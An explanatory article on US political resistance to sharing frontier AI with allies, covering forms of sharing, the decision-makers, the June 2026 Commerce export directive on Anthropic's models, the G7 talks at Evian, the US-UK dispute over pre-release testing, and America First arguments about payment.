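# American political resistance to sharing advanced AI with allies

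## What would sharing AI with allies involve, and who in Washington decides?

American political resistance to sharing advanced AI with allies is opposition to letting friendly countries use the most capable AI systems, vote on how they are developed, or receive a share of the money they make. It matters abroad because a few American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build most of the strongest systems. If the Japanese or Australian government wants one for its hospitals or navy, it must buy from a US company under US law, or use a weaker model or a Chinese one.

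Sharing AI can mean different things, and politicians who oppose one form may accept another. A senator might welcome British hospitals paying for an American model but refuse to let British ministers vote on its release.

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, so a model leaves the category when better ones overtake it. On 2 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, with a section on the secure deployment of frontier models. SOFX's *Trump Signs AI Order Putting NSA at Center of Pre-Release Model Testing* (2026) reports that, under the order, the National Security Agency (NSA) runs classified benchmark tests to decide which models the government counts as "covered". An allied government without access to the tests cannot tell in advance which models will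 be covered.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. In the defence policy act for fiscal 2026, Congress ordered the Pentagon to set up a committee on the military implications of AGI and other advanced AI, as DefenseScoop (2025) reported. Most writers on AI use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human, but Trump uses "super intelligence" as a new name for AI in general. An executive order of 29 September 2026 adopted his usage, according to the Hindustan Times, so a federal document about super intelligence may concern an ordinary chatbot.

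An ally is a country with a US defence treaty, such as Japan, or a close intelligence partnership, such as New Zealand. Other friendly states, such as the United Arab Emirates, are partners. Export controls are US rules that require a licence before listed technology goes abroad or to foreign nationals, including those working in American laboratories.

### Five things an ally might get

Access is permission to use American models or chips. A Japanese hospital that pays for an American model to read its scans has access, and so does an Australian university that buys Nvidia chips under licence. Washington can withdraw access, as it did in June 2026 when a directive cut allies off from frontier models.

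Part-ownership means holding a stake in a company or project that builds AI. The Japanese investment group SoftBank, for example, is a large shareholder in OpenAI, but its shares give the Japanese government no vote in OpenAI's affairs.

In joint development, engineers from two or more countries build a system together and each side keeps the know-how. American, British and Australian teams, for example, might train a model to detect submarines using their navies' pooled sonar recordings. AUKUS Pillar II, the part of the three countries' defence pact that covers advanced military technology, already provides a framework for such work.

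A binding say is a vote or veto over how an AI system is built or used. Britain would have one if it and the United States agreed that neither would release a jointly built model without the other's consent. A promise to consult Britain first would not be enough, because the United States could still release the model over Britain's objections.

Gain-sharing means dividing the profits or other benefits of AI between countries under an agreement. For example, the United States could tax its AI companies' profits and pay a fixed portion to Canada. A discount for Canadian customers would not be gain-sharing, because it would only make access cheaper.

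An ally can have one of the five forms of sharing without the others. A customer has only access, and a shareholder may have no vote and no right to see the technology. The forms also differ in how easily Washington can take them back. An official can revoke a licence quickly, but an ally with a veto can use it to block attempts to take the veto away. If American politicians mainly fear losing control, they can be expected to oppose giving allies a binding say far more than giving them access.

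### Proposals for allied participation

Several writers have proposed arrangements in which allies would take part in an American-led AI effort. They bundle the five kinds quite differently.

In "Chips for Peace" (2024), Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, proposed a club of countries that would make three linked commitments. They would regulate frontier AI within their own borders, share the benefits of safe systems widely, and coordinate export controls on AI hardware and cloud computing so that countries outside the club could not undercut the rules. The name comes from Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 offer of civilian nuclear technology to countries that would keep to peaceful uses. Allies have something to trade because they hold much of the chip supply chain. The Dutch company ASML, for example, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips.

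Of the five kinds of sharing, O'Keefe offers allies access and some gain-sharing, in return for regulating their own developers and helping with export controls. Allies would help set common standards but have no vote over an American company's decisions. NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks* reports that Trump has rejected pleas for more regulation of AI and relies on a voluntary agreement with the companies. On present policy, then, the United States would have trouble meeting its own club's commitment to regulate.

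In his essay "Situational Awareness" (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expected the US government to take charge of AGI development within a few years and wanted a coalition of democracies to join it. His model for the inner circle was the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Roosevelt and Churchill pooled their countries' work on the atomic bomb and promised that neither country would use it against a third without the other's consent. Britain would belong because of London-based Google DeepMind, Japan and South Korea because of their chip industries, and other democratic allies because of their industrial capacity. A wider group of countries would get the peaceful applications of AI in exchange for limits on what they built themselves.

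Aschenbrenner's inner circle would develop AI jointly and, if its members followed the Quebec Agreement faithfully, have a binding say over its use. The outer circle would get access. He thought allies would bring money, talent and control of the supply chain, and would check whoever held the resulting power. But he only sketched the coalition and gave no voting rules, which an American sceptic would want to see first. The Quebec Agreement is a mixed precedent for sharing the gains, since it let the American president set the terms of Britain's post-war commercial benefits.

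William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar's "Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance" (2025) drew instead on Intelsat, a satellite consortium whose member countries held shares and had votes in proportion to them. A similar arrangement for AI would give countries both part-ownership and a say in decisions.

### Who can grant or block each kind

American companies own the models, so sharing them first requires a company's consent or a law that overrides it. Which officials then decide depends on what the ally wants.

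| What the ally gets | Who can grant it | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The company, with a Commerce Department licence where the rules require one | Commerce or the president; Congress by law |
| Part-ownership | The company's owners, subject to review by CFIUS | The president, usually on CFIUS's recommendation |
| Joint development | The president and the Pentagon, with money from Congress | The State or Commerce Department by refusing a licence; either house by refusing funds |
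| Binding say | The president for a time; Congress by law; the president and two-thirds of the Senate by treaty | The president; either house on a law; just over a third of the Senate on a treaty |
| Gain-sharing | Congress by law; a company by contract | Either house; the president by veto |

The Commerce Department has the widest discretion. Under a 2018 law, its Bureau of Industry and Security decides which chips and models need a licence and for which destinations, and it can change these requirements without a vote in Congress. In January 2025, under President Biden, it published a rule that gave 18 allies and partners easy access to advanced chips and capped sales to most other countries. In May 2025, under President Trump, it announced that it would drop the rule, days before companies had to comply. Allies had no formal role in either decision.

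The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of agencies chaired by the Treasury, reviews foreign purchases for security risks. It can clear a deal, attach conditions, or send it to the president, who alone can forbid it. CFIUS usually cannot review small passive stakes, but it can review a minority stake in a sensitive industry that brings a board seat or access to unpublished technical work. Qualifying investors from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom are exempt from review of such minority stakes, but not of takeovers.

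Joint development raises licensing issues as soon as engineers in different countries exchange controlled technical information. The State Department administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the US rules on exports of weapons and military know-how. Under ITAR, an engineer who emails a controlled design to a colleague in Adelaide has exported it, even if both work on the same project.

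Giving an ally a binding say is harder. A president can promise one by executive agreement, without a Senate vote, as Roosevelt did at Quebec. But few in Congress knew of that promise, and in 1946 Congress passed an atomic energy act that shut Britain out of the technology. An ally that wanted a more secure promise would ask for a statute, which both houses must pass, or a treaty, which needs two-thirds of the senators present, so 34 can defeat it if all 100 vote.

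The proposals also tend to overlook that Washington has little binding authority of its own to share. SOFX reports that under the June order, developers may choose to give federal agencies access to an advanced model up to 30 days before they deploy it to other trusted partners. The accord that AI executives signed at the White House in September 2026 is also voluntary, although Trump calls it "morally binding". Export controls let him stop a model from going abroad, but they do not let him decide how a company trains it or when Americans may use it. Before a president could give London a veto over those decisions, Congress would have to grant him that power.

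Gain-sharing depends on Congress even more plainly, since the executive branch cannot spend tax revenue that Congress has not appropriated.

### The balance after the 2026 midterms

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026. They will hold the Senate by 56 seats to 44, their largest advantage there in 16 years, after Mary Peltola's victory in Alaska gave them a ninth seat previously held by Republicans, according to KSL's *Democrats flipped 9 US Senate seats* (2026). By late November they had won 259 of the 435 House seats and Republicans 173, with three races undecided, according to The Korea Times' *Democrats clinch historic House majority of at least 259 seats* (2026). Minnesota was due to certify a recounted race that the Democrat led by 324 votes on 8 December, and Louisiana was due to hold two runoffs on 12 December, according to The Rio Times' *US Democrats Prepare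 to Take Both Chambers* (2026).

The new Congress sits from 3 January 2027, and Trump keeps the veto. Overriding it takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 House members and 67 senators if everyone votes. Democrats would therefore need 11 Republican senators and between 28 and 31 House Republicans, depending on the open races. Most bills need 60 senators to reach a vote, so Democrats would need four Republicans even for those. A treaty would need 11 Republican senators, as an override would, and a president willing to submit it. The UN disability convention failed in the Senate in 2012 with 61 votes in favour.

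Winning Congress gives Democrats more power to block policy than to make it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Democrats Win Control of Congress* (2026) lists their new powers: control of spending, committee chairs who can subpoena officials, and the Senate's power over nominees to national security and diplomatic posts. Democrats can use these powers to influence allies' access to AI, because the Senate must confirm the official who runs export controls and a committee can make that official explain a refused licence in public. They are less useful for giving allies a binding say or a share of the gains, since both would require new law. The Council's experts expect the lack of a veto-proof majority to limit what Democrats can do about Trump's policy towards European allies.

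There is little sign that Democrats will make sharing AI with allies a priority. The Korea Times describes a 100-day agenda of health care, living costs and oversight of the administration. Trump said before the election that he would "veto everything" from a Democratic Congress, but on 20 November he said he might work with Democrats on health care. A bill on the subject would have to be added to that short list or included in a larger bill, such as the annual defence act.

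### The Super Intelligence Force

Within the executive branch, Trump has put a new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, in charge of coordinating AI policy. He announced it on 4 October 2026 and named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), Trump said its purpose is "to ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence" and to protect the interests of all Americans. The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are members, the Hindustan Times reports, and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice takes part from outside government. The leadership includes nobody from Commerce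 or State, the departments that license exports.

The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day period, according to Stan (2026), *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. By that count, the period ends on 12 February 2027. Press accounts differ slightly on what the deadline covers. The Hindustan Times describes a report due to Trump within 120 days on AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible costs of too much regulation. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* cites a White House account that the group itself will last 120 days. Both could be true. The task force has separately commissioned the president's science advisers to study risks in cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and control of models.

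None of these reported subjects concerns allies. That is weak evidence of what the report will contain, because the White House has published little detail and a section on standards for advanced models could easily cover models sold abroad. Still, the work so far has been domestic. Michael's committee is designing a system for laboratories to warn the government of breaches and hacks, Kupor's covers critical infrastructure, and Ferguson's covers law enforcement. On 3 December the task force met the accord's six signatories (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic). The companies agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

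The first meeting discussed no new laws or rules, NDTV reports, although the charter reportedly raises the question of whether laboratories should have a legal duty to report security breaches. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that the initiative lacks a durable strategy with authority from Congress. An ally would have the same worry about any promise the task force made, since a later president could drop it. The task force reports its findings to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, while the Pentagon's committee on advanced AI must report to Congress by 31 January 2027, twelve days before the task force's time runs out, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025).

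## What happened when Washington cut allies off from frontier models in 2026?

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick barred every foreign national from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, unless the company first obtained a licence. The ban applied equally to people in Britain, Japan and China, and to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It had no reliable way to tell which users were American, so it switched both models off for everyone. The controls lasted 18 days.

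Mythos 5 is unusually good at finding security holes in software, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations. Fable 5, which Anthropic released to the public on 9 June, is the same model with added safeguards against hacking. Any Canadian or German firm that had started using Fable lost access to it three days later. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the loss also weakened allies' cyber capabilities.

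### The power Lutnick used

Lutnick acted through an "is informed" letter, a private notice from the Bureau of Industry and Security requiring one company to get a licence for exports that the published rules allow without one. He cited two powers, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the bureau require a licence when it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

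Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. The bureau had told companies in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting a foreigner use software over the internet was not an export. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the bureau authority over remote use, which suggests its sponsors thought the bureau lacked it. The directive's reach mattered most to allies. The regulation concerns particular countries, but Lutnick used it to require a licence for every foreigner in the world. Mayer Brown found no precedent for such a broad requirement. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive, arguing among other things that Lutnick had exceeded his authority.

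Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau, defended the process before the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications, but Kessler said a letter of this kind did not need their sign-off (S&P Global, 2026). The State Department, which manages America's alliances, therefore had no required role in a decision that cut off every ally.

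The directive came ten days after Trump signed Executive Order 14409 in June, which lets developers volunteer their models for government testing. Under its text, nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a compulsory licence. Lutnick relied on export law instead, so he did not breach that clause, but the directive put pressure on developers to volunteer. When Representative Ami Bera, a California Democrat, asked how the government could make the next laboratory come forward, Kessler replied that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread.

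The order does not mention allies. Developers and officials are to choose "trusted partners" for early access to help protect critical infrastructure, and the only operators given as examples are rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. The agencies had until 1 August to set the threshold for a "covered" model, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Lutnick acted seven weeks before that deadline.

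### Two accounts of the reason

In his letter, Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. The public argument was mostly about a narrower issue, a "jailbreak" (a way around a model's safeguards) that Amazon's researchers had found in Fable 5. Amazon alerted the government.

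The administration and Anthropic disagree about nearly everything that followed. The officials' account below comes mainly from Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. The company's account comes from its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) and from people close to it who spoke to Fox Business.

| Point in dispute | The administration's account | Anthropic's account |
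|---|---|---|
| How serious the flaw was | Amazon and five other companies found a workaround that opened Mythos's full hacking abilities to users of Fable | A narrow technique turned up a few minor, already known weaknesses, which other public models could find without any jailbreak |
| What officials told the company | They raised the problem, and the company brushed them off | They gave no details at first and asked it to withdraw Fable within 90 minutes |
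| Whether its leaders engaged | The company said that chief executive Dario Amodei was at a wellness retreat and out of reach | There was no retreat, and executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes |
| Whether a ban was necessary | The company could have avoided it by engaging more seriously | It never refused a fix, and the same standard would halt new releases across the industry |

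Outsiders have little evidence with which to check either account. The officials spoke anonymously, Lutnick's letter gave no technical details of the flaw, and Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in calling it minor. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts sided with the company in an open letter to Lutnick, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. But Anthropic had also said that no developer can yet make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks and that someone would probably find a far more general jailbreak. The officials' worry was reasonable, but their case for treating this flaw as an emergency is much harder to judge.

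Britain had particular reason to feel aggrieved. The directive barred its citizens from Fable after its AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, had spent the weeks before launch helping to probe the model's safeguards.

### The talks at Evian

G7 leaders met at Evian in France from 15 to 17 June, starting three days after the directive. Keir Starmer, then the British prime minister, asked for an exemption for British citizens and companies. An administration official told the New York Post that exempting another country would be "completely illogical", according to Human Events' *Trump admin will not give G7 allies access* (2026). City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* reported that a source quoted by the Telegraph put Britain's chance of special treatment at zero. Officials suggested that any relaxation would probably apply worldwide.

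Other leaders discussed a broader "trusted partners" scheme that would let countries or companies outside the United States use advanced American models, chiefly to strengthen their cyber defences. French President Emmanuel Macron argued that nobody would buy American AI if Washington might shut it off at any moment, according to a Reuters report in Japan Today. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen appealed to mutual interest, since Europe and America already rely on each other's technology and financial systems. German Chancellor Friedrich Merz said the potential of the new technologies should be available to all countries. Diplomats told The National that trusted partners would help keep China from catching up.

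All of these are arguments for access. The Europeans wanted to be included in the American system of control, and in the reported talks no ally asked for a vote on which models American companies release or for a share of their profits. Von der Leyen praised the steps Washington had taken to make companies release powerful models responsibly. The broadest claim came from an American, Sam Altman of OpenAI, who told the leaders that democratic governments rather than labs should decide how to govern AI.

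Macron predicted progress within weeks. In their joint statement, the leaders asked officials to study how frontier models could affect financial stability, productivity and jobs, according to Reuters.

Washington then applied the phrase "trusted partners" to its own list. On 26 June Lutnick sent Anthropic a second letter that lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for organisations named in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff. Anthropic described the recipients as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. A Japanese engineer could therefore use Mythos 5 at an American utility on the list but not at a Japanese utility. The controls on Fable 5 stayed in place for everyone. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

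On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic could then offer Fable 5 abroad without a licence, so allied customers no longer needed an exemption. But Anthropic had always limited Mythos to selected organisations, and the White House soon became involved in selecting them. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) cites CNBC's sources, who said in July that the administration was deciding who could use the most advanced models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The White House called the arrangement voluntary. By September American companies were competing for places in the trusted-partner programme without clear rules for getting in, according to The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist*.

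It is unclear whether the G7 governments took their own scheme any further. The existing trusted-partner programme is a list controlled by the United States, and its published purpose is to protect American infrastructure.

### What Congress defended

The first organised response came from the House on 18 June, when two California Democrats, Sam Liccardo and Ted Lieu, and two Republicans, Jay Obernolte of California and Scott Franklin of Florida, sent Lutnick a letter. Representative Liccardo's office (2026) published it. They asked him twelve questions, including which legal powers he relied on, whether he had followed the required consultation with other agencies, what evidence he had of a military intelligence risk, whether unrestricted models had the same abilities, and whether other developers would receive similar letters.

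The four did not mention allies. They objected to an unexplained rule that could disrupt American companies, researchers and users. Clear criteria would also help allies, but only as a side effect.

Andrew Garbarino, the New York Republican who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, said the administration was right to treat advanced hacking abilities as a security matter, but warned against disadvantaging "American companies, allied partners, or critical infrastructure defenders", according to CyberScoop's *Lawmakers leery about Trump administration's Anthropic order*. He said such groups need the best tools to protect American networks. This argument for allied access is narrow, but it may have lasting appeal to Republicans because it is based on American security rather than generosity.

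Other members focused on process or on Anthropic. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on Garbarino's committee, complained that political appointees were making decisions that belonged to experts. Angus King, a Maine independent who sits with the Democrats, was sceptical because the administration openly disliked the company. Republican senator Mike Rounds withheld judgement until he had a briefing, and his colleague Rand Paul had nothing to say. At Kessler's hearing in July, Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on Foreign Affairs, objected that the administration was making policy through private letters to individual companies.

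The fullest defence of allied access came on 3 August from five Democratic senators: Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly. In a letter published by Senator Gillibrand's office (2026), they told six senior officials that allies might doubt whether American systems would "be reliably available when needed", and that allies and companies could then turn to Chinese models, which are cheap and easy to deploy. One of their nine questions was how the administration would avoid disrupting access for allied and partner users whom officials did not consider a security risk.

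The evidence they gave for a drift towards China was thin. They noted that shares in a blacklisted Chinese laboratory roughly doubled after the June directive, but that reflects investors' expectations rather than purchases by allied governments. They also cited a company that used a Chinese model to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's models because American models' safeguards had blocked its requests. A promise of uninterrupted access would not have prevented that.

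The senators defended only one of the five kinds of sharing, which was access. They wanted a law that set public standards for restricting models and let affected companies appeal. Congress would write the law and American officials would apply it. An allied government would benefit considerably from knowing the rules in advance, but it could not vote on them or appeal decisions itself. The senators did not raise joint development, ownership or the division of profits either. Their party takes control of the Senate in January, so the letter is a fair guide to what sympathetic Democrats might offer allies first.

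### The dispute over British testing

Britain set up the AI Security Institute in 2023. Developers give it models before release by agreement, and it reports what the models can do and how people might misuse them. The institute has privileged access but cannot stop a release.

In September 2026 the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that it had not received Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. Anthropic said the model was available only to a set of American organisations. Politico then reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from the institute until the US government had tested them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, whose report appears in Business Standard's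 *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

A senior American official said that the White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models, and that this had been its policy "with every new frontier model". The claim of a settled policy is doubtful, because the institute had helped test Fable 5 before its release in June, and de Zoete told the committee that it had also tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before launch. American testers may have gone first each time. But the British government had come to expect early access, and the request made that access conditional on American approval.

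The timing was awkward for Prime Minister Andy Burnham, who was at the United Nations that week promoting the institute as a leader in global AI safety. Trump dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme".

Washington appears to have backed down about two weeks later. The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed the request, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. The White House and both companies did not immediately reply when Reuters asked for comment. Later events fit the report. The institute published tests of GPT-6 Astra and a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 1 December, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*. Both completed a simulated attack on a company network that the institute had spent five months building, and GPT-6.2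 Astra needed just over five hours. The institute plans to run the test on other companies' models.

If American testers had to go first, allies' access would also depend on how quickly those testers worked. The Commerce Department's testing centre has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and no permanent director, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). The NSA does some of the testing too, but allies could still wait a long time.

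Britain has since worked on cooperation that needs less from Washington. On 13 October it renewed a partnership with Canada to share information on frontier risks and coordinate evaluations, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), but neither country can test an American model that its developer withholds. Burnham also wants a "pact" on AI safety at the G20 summit he will host in Manchester in November 2027. He would need American support, but the administration resists international rules, according to a Politico account relayed in Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*. Washington is more willing to recruit allies to guard technology. Britain, Japan, Australia and others signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains in November, as reported in The National's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*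 (2026).

### Allies, misuse or Anthropic?

The administration's quarrel with Anthropic predated the directive. The company had refused Pentagon contract terms that would have let the military use its models for any lawful purpose, because it wanted to rule out mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its models, and in March the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). The National reported that Trump also called the firm "radical left" and "woke" in a social media post. If other public models could find the same weaknesses, as Anthropic claimed, the government's treatment of the company looks selective.

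But Anthropic's feud with the White House does not explain why allies had to wait. OpenAI had no such feud, yet on 26 June it limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. By 2 September Lutnick was introducing an Anthropic co-founder to G20 ministers and describing the company as "back on the right side", according to Axios' *Lutnick* (2026). The request to keep new models from British testers, which came to light later that month, covered both companies. The feud probably explains why Anthropic received an order in June while OpenAI received a request.

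Fear of misuse explains more. Before the June directive, officials were already worried about a South Korean telecommunications company to which Anthropic had given access to Mythos. They considered export controls but held off when Anthropic revoked the company's access, according to Duncan (2026), in *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration's Anthropic restrictions*. Although South Korea is a treaty ally, officials still seem to have regarded the company as a place from which dangerous technology could leak. This differs from hostility to allies, though it affects them in much the same way.

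The choice of legal tool also widened the damage. A jailbreak works equally well for American and foreign users, so banning only foreigners was an odd remedy for a flawed safeguard. Allies were cut off partly because export controls, the quickest power available to Lutnick, apply only to foreigners, and American law gave him no comparable way to stop domestic use.

Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, called the directive "cartoonish" and could not tell whether the motive was to punish Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. He was appalled that the ban covered Britain, but he did not suggest that the motive was hostility to allies. The reported American objections at Evian were also about security, rather than the more usual America First complaint about payment.

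Even so, officials made some choices that were specifically about allies, and these put allies behind Americans. They refused Starmer's request when they could have licensed British users, they put American organisations first when Mythos 5 returned, and in September they asked for American testing before British testing. In two of the three cases they relented within weeks, which suggests that they gave allied access low priority more than that they were firmly opposed to it.

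Mythos 5.1 fits this reading least well. Lutnick had reconciled with Anthropic by September and American organisations were already using the model, yet a British government laboratory that had tested Anthropic's safeguards did not have access. The reversal in October should have removed the obstacle. But the institute's December results cover only OpenAI's models and do not show whether Anthropic has resumed sharing its own.

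## Why do America First politicians say allies must pay for American technology?

Supporters of America First, the political movement led by Trump, believe that alliances must yield direct returns to the United States, and they have long complained that allies take American protection without paying their share. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) described the AI restrictions as part of this "transactional approach to alliances". The official who defended the refusal to exempt G7 allies in June 2026 was an exception, speaking of "America making sure the technology is protected" rather than of money, according to Human Events.

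Applied to AI, the argument has four steps:

1. Americans bore the cost and risk of building frontier AI.
2. Allies spent too little on their own defence, and they regulate and tax American technology companies.
3. Countries that did not pay for a technology have no claim to control it or share its profits.
4. Access is therefore a favour, and Washington may set a price for it.

Vance, Trump and the White House have each made parts of this argument, but their main statements on AI never contain all four steps. The link between allied defence budgets and AI is mostly commentators' inference.

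### What they have said about AI

Vance came closest to the claim about cost and risk in his speech to the Paris AI summit on 11 February 2025. According to Roll Call's transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he said light regulation had encouraged American innovators to make "unparalleled R & D investments". He expected the United States to receive over half of the roughly $700 billion the world would spend on AI in 2028. He also said the country "possesses all components across the full AI stack", from chip design to applications.

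At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance complained about foreign regulation but did not ask other governments for payment. He criticised the EU's rules on online content and the cost of its privacy law for small firms. He was also troubled by reports that foreign governments might tighten "the screws on US tech companies", and said America would not accept it. He said America wanted to partner with everyone present, as long as international rules helped AI to grow. The United States did not sign the summit's joint statement, in which more than 60 countries promised to make AI more accessible, according to the Associated Press (2025).

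Vance went on from Paris to the Munich Security Conference that week. He was expected to press NATO members there for more money for Ukraine, according to Washington Examiner's *JD Vance praises AI as 'most promising' technology seen 'in generations'* (2025). Although he had both complaints to make on the same trip, he did not combine them in Paris.

In an interview that Axios (2026) published on 19 June, just after the Evian summit, Marc Caputo told Trump that France wanted the United States to share more on AI. Trump did not name a price. "The problem we have is that we are leading everybody by a lot," he replied. He said he had heard, "maybe it's wrong", that Europe's best AI company ranked 187th in the world, but gave no source. He then criticised Britain for leaving North Sea oil in the ground.

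That answer stands out because Trump talked about payment elsewhere in the interview. He said the United States had recovered the cost of its war in Venezuela many times over in oil, and that India used to "rip us off" in trade. On AI, he seemed to think Europe had fallen behind through its own mistakes, but he did not say it owed America anything.

In *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025), the White House promised to export American chips, models and applications to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance", provided that buyers met American security requirements. Under the plan, allies should also copy US export controls and not "backfill", which means selling China the goods that American companies may not. If allies did backfill, Washington should use secondary tariffs and the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which lets it control goods made abroad with American technology. These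 conditions require allies to follow American export policy rather than pay money.

*America's AI Action Plan* accuses adversaries, not allies, of "free-riding" on American innovation and investment. It presents exports as serving America's own interests, and calls a failure to meet foreign demand "an unforced error" that would drive customers to rivals. Crowell & Moring's *Export Controls and America's AI Action Plan* (2025) points out that the plan does not define the alliance that countries are supposed to join. Chatham House's *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) argues that allies might be disappointed to be treated as a market and offered no incentives.

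In August 2025, Trump posted a message threatening countries that tax or regulate digital services with tariffs and with restrictions on exports of America's "Highly Protected Technology and Chips". He wrote that American technology companies were neither the world's "piggy bank" nor its "doormat", as Washington Examiner's *Trump threatens additional tariffs on countries imposing digital taxes* reported. This is the clearest example of an America First politician demanding something in return for advanced technology, in this case the repeal of foreign taxes and rules.

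Only the White House's *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2025) connects technology to allied defence efforts. In a passage quoted by the research firm Kharon, the administration offers help to countries that take more responsibility for security in their own regions and align their export controls with America's. The help would "potentially" include "more favorable treatment on commercial matters, technology sharing, and defense procurement". The passage does not name AI. In *Key Takeaways from the 2025 National Security Strategy*, the law firm Akin Gump expects the reward to be mainly defence exports.

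| Statement | Is it about AI? | What other countries are to do | Does it raise allied defence spending? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vance in Paris, February 2025 | Yes | Regulate AI and American companies lightly | No |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Yes | Buy American, meet security standards, copy export controls | No |
| Trump's post, August 2025 | Chips and unspecified "technology" | Drop digital taxes and rules | No |
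| National Security Strategy, November 2025 | "Technology sharing" in general | Do more for regional security, align export controls | Yes |
| Trump's Axios interview, June 2026 | Yes | Nothing specific | No |

### Did Americans pay for it?

American companies have spent far more on frontier models than companies in any allied country, so the claim about cost has a sound basis. It is less clear that Americans as a nation paid. Federal research money supported computer science for decades, but private investors financed most of the recent models, and not all of those investors are American. Vance's forecast is about where companies will invest, so a Japanese-funded data centre in Texas would count towards the American half.

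Vance's claim that the United States has every component of AI is wrong if it includes manufacturing. His examples were chip design, algorithms and applications, and he described American-made chips as something the administration would ensure. Five months later, the White House wrote in its action plan that "America and its close allies" hold near-monopolies on many critical steps in making chips.

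Much of the technology behind an Nvidia AI chip comes from abroad. Nvidia designs the chip in California, but the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of Nvidia's advanced chips. TSMC prints them with machines that only the Dutch company ASML can make, and the German company Zeiss supplies the mirrors inside those machines. Japanese companies make most of the light-sensitive chemicals that coat the silicon. The fast memory beside the processor comes mainly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea. All of these countries are treaty allies of the United States except Taiwan, a partner whose defence treaty with the United States ended in 1980.

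Allies have also supplied people and capital. DeepMind started in London in 2010, and Google bought it four years later. SoftBank has put tens of billions of dollars into OpenAI.

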